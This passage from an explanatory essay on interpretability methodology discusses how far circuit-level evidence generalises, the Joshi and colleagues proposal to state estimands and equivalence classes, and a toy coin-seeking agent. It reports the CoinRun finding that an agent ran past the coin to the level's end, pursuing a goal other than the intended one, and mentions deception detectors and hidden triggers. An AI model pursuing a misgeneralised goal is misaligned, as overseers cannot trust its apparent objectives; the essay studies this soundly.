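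The guarantee also covers only an average, so 95 per cent recovery could mean no recovery at all on one prompt in twenty. Asiaee says that the method estimates a quantity and cannot establish whether an explanation captures the right causal structure. For premises 2 and 3, the method can show that failures are uncommon in a population researchers can sample, which is often enough for routine use but not for finding a hidden trigger.

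### Stating what the evidence supports

Many claims about circuits do not specify any population of inputs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to state three things:

- the *estimand*, which is the exact quantity they are trying to measure;
- the *intervention class*, which is the set of changes that the claim concerns;
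- the *equivalence class*, which is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart.

For the IOI circuit, the estimand could be the average margin between the two names on prompts from the 15 templates. The intervention class could be replacing the other heads' outputs with averages from similar sentences. The equivalence class would then include both the algorithm that removes a repeated name and the one that only makes it less likely. Readers could then see that a prompt with two repeated names falls outside the evidence.

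Joshi and colleagues illustrate the last item with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them would not show which is which, but a magnet would. The explanations that remain possible therefore depend on the tests researchers can perform. This also applies to generalisation. Evidence that changing an activation makes a model refuse harmful requests in the tested conditions does not show that the effect will persist against new methods of getting round the refusal.

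In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. For example, some papers reported patching results by calling a set of components "the" circuit for a task. These judgements depend on how one reads common verbs such as "encodes", and the researchers grant that some of this wording may be convention. The study is therefore better evidence that papers word their claims loosely than that their findings are false.

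Neel Nanda and colleagues defended a more pragmatic view in 2025. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose a proxy task on which success would mean progress towards their real goal, then judge a method by its performance on that task. If a method for detecting deception catches deceptive answers in a realistic test, it is useful even if nobody knows whether it found a unique mechanism. This approach also reduces the risk that researchers will improve internal measures that have little to do with what a model does.

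Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the proxy and fail at the real goal. They cite detectors based on sparse autoencoder features, which worked on familiar data and failed when the data changed. Their reply is convincing when the real goal concerns conditions that researchers cannot test. When researchers can keep testing a method in the conditions where people use it, the pragmatic view seems right, because they will see each new failure and can respond to it. But then they are relying on repeated tests and no longer need to extrapolate very far from the circuit.

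Stating the three items does not make premise 2 or 3 true. Joshi and colleagues recommend transportability for judging when results carry over, but they leave open whether it can be used to predict which prompts a change to a model will have the correct effect on.

### Does the agent want the coin?

Suppose researchers train an agent to play a video game in which it runs and jumps to reach a coin. In every training level, the coin is at the far right, next to the end of the level. After studying the agent's network, someone claims that the agent seeks the coin rather than the end of the level, and predicts that it will go to the coin wherever the coin is.

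The claim can pass a strict test and still be wrong. Let c be 1 if the coin is to the agent's right and −1 if it is to the left, and let e be the same for the end of the level. Suppose the agent moves right whenever

2c + 3e

is positive, and otherwise moves left. In training both c and e are 1, so the total is 5. If a researcher sets the second term to zero, the total is 2 and the agent still moves right. The coin circuit alone therefore reproduces every choice of direction the agent makes in training. Now put the coin on the left. The circuit gives −2 and predicts a move to the left, but the full total is −2 + 3 = 1, so the agent runs right, away from the coin.

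For premise 1, researchers would need evidence that the part they call a coin detector responds to coins. Training levels can't provide this, because a detector for the end of the level would respond at the same moments. Researchers could edit pictures from the game to show a coin without the end of the level, and the end without a coin. They should also patch the detector's value while the rest of the network is running. Changing c to −1 in a training level lowers the total from 5 to 1 but leaves the direction unchanged, which would suggest that something else also controls the agent.

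Premise 2 would require evidence that the detector and the parts of the network that use its output work the same way when the coin is elsewhere. A detector trained only on coins beside a wall might miss one in the middle of a level. Researchers could show the network many pictures of such levels and compare the detector's readings with the coin's true position. They would then need to patch the detector in those levels to see whether it still affects movement as much.

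Evidence for premise 3 would have to rule out a second influence, such as the term 3e. Since either term alone is enough to send the agent right in training, researchers would have to test components together, in levels where the coin and the end lie in different directions. If the network were small enough, they could instead try to prove that no combination of the remaining components ever outweighs the coin's influence. A statistical guarantee would cover only levels from the same generator as the sample.

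Researchers can also test the agent's goal directly by moving the coin and watching what the agent does. Lauro Langosco and colleagues did this in a game called CoinRun, in work published in 2022, and found that the agent often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Watching the agent took far less work than tracing its circuits would have, and it settled the question for those levels. The internal evidence would be more useful if two possible goals led to different actions only in a situation that nobody could stage beforehand. Researchers could not sample that situation to check premises 2 and 3, so they would have to support them by reading the weights, patching in values they expect the situation to produce, or giving a proof that covers it.
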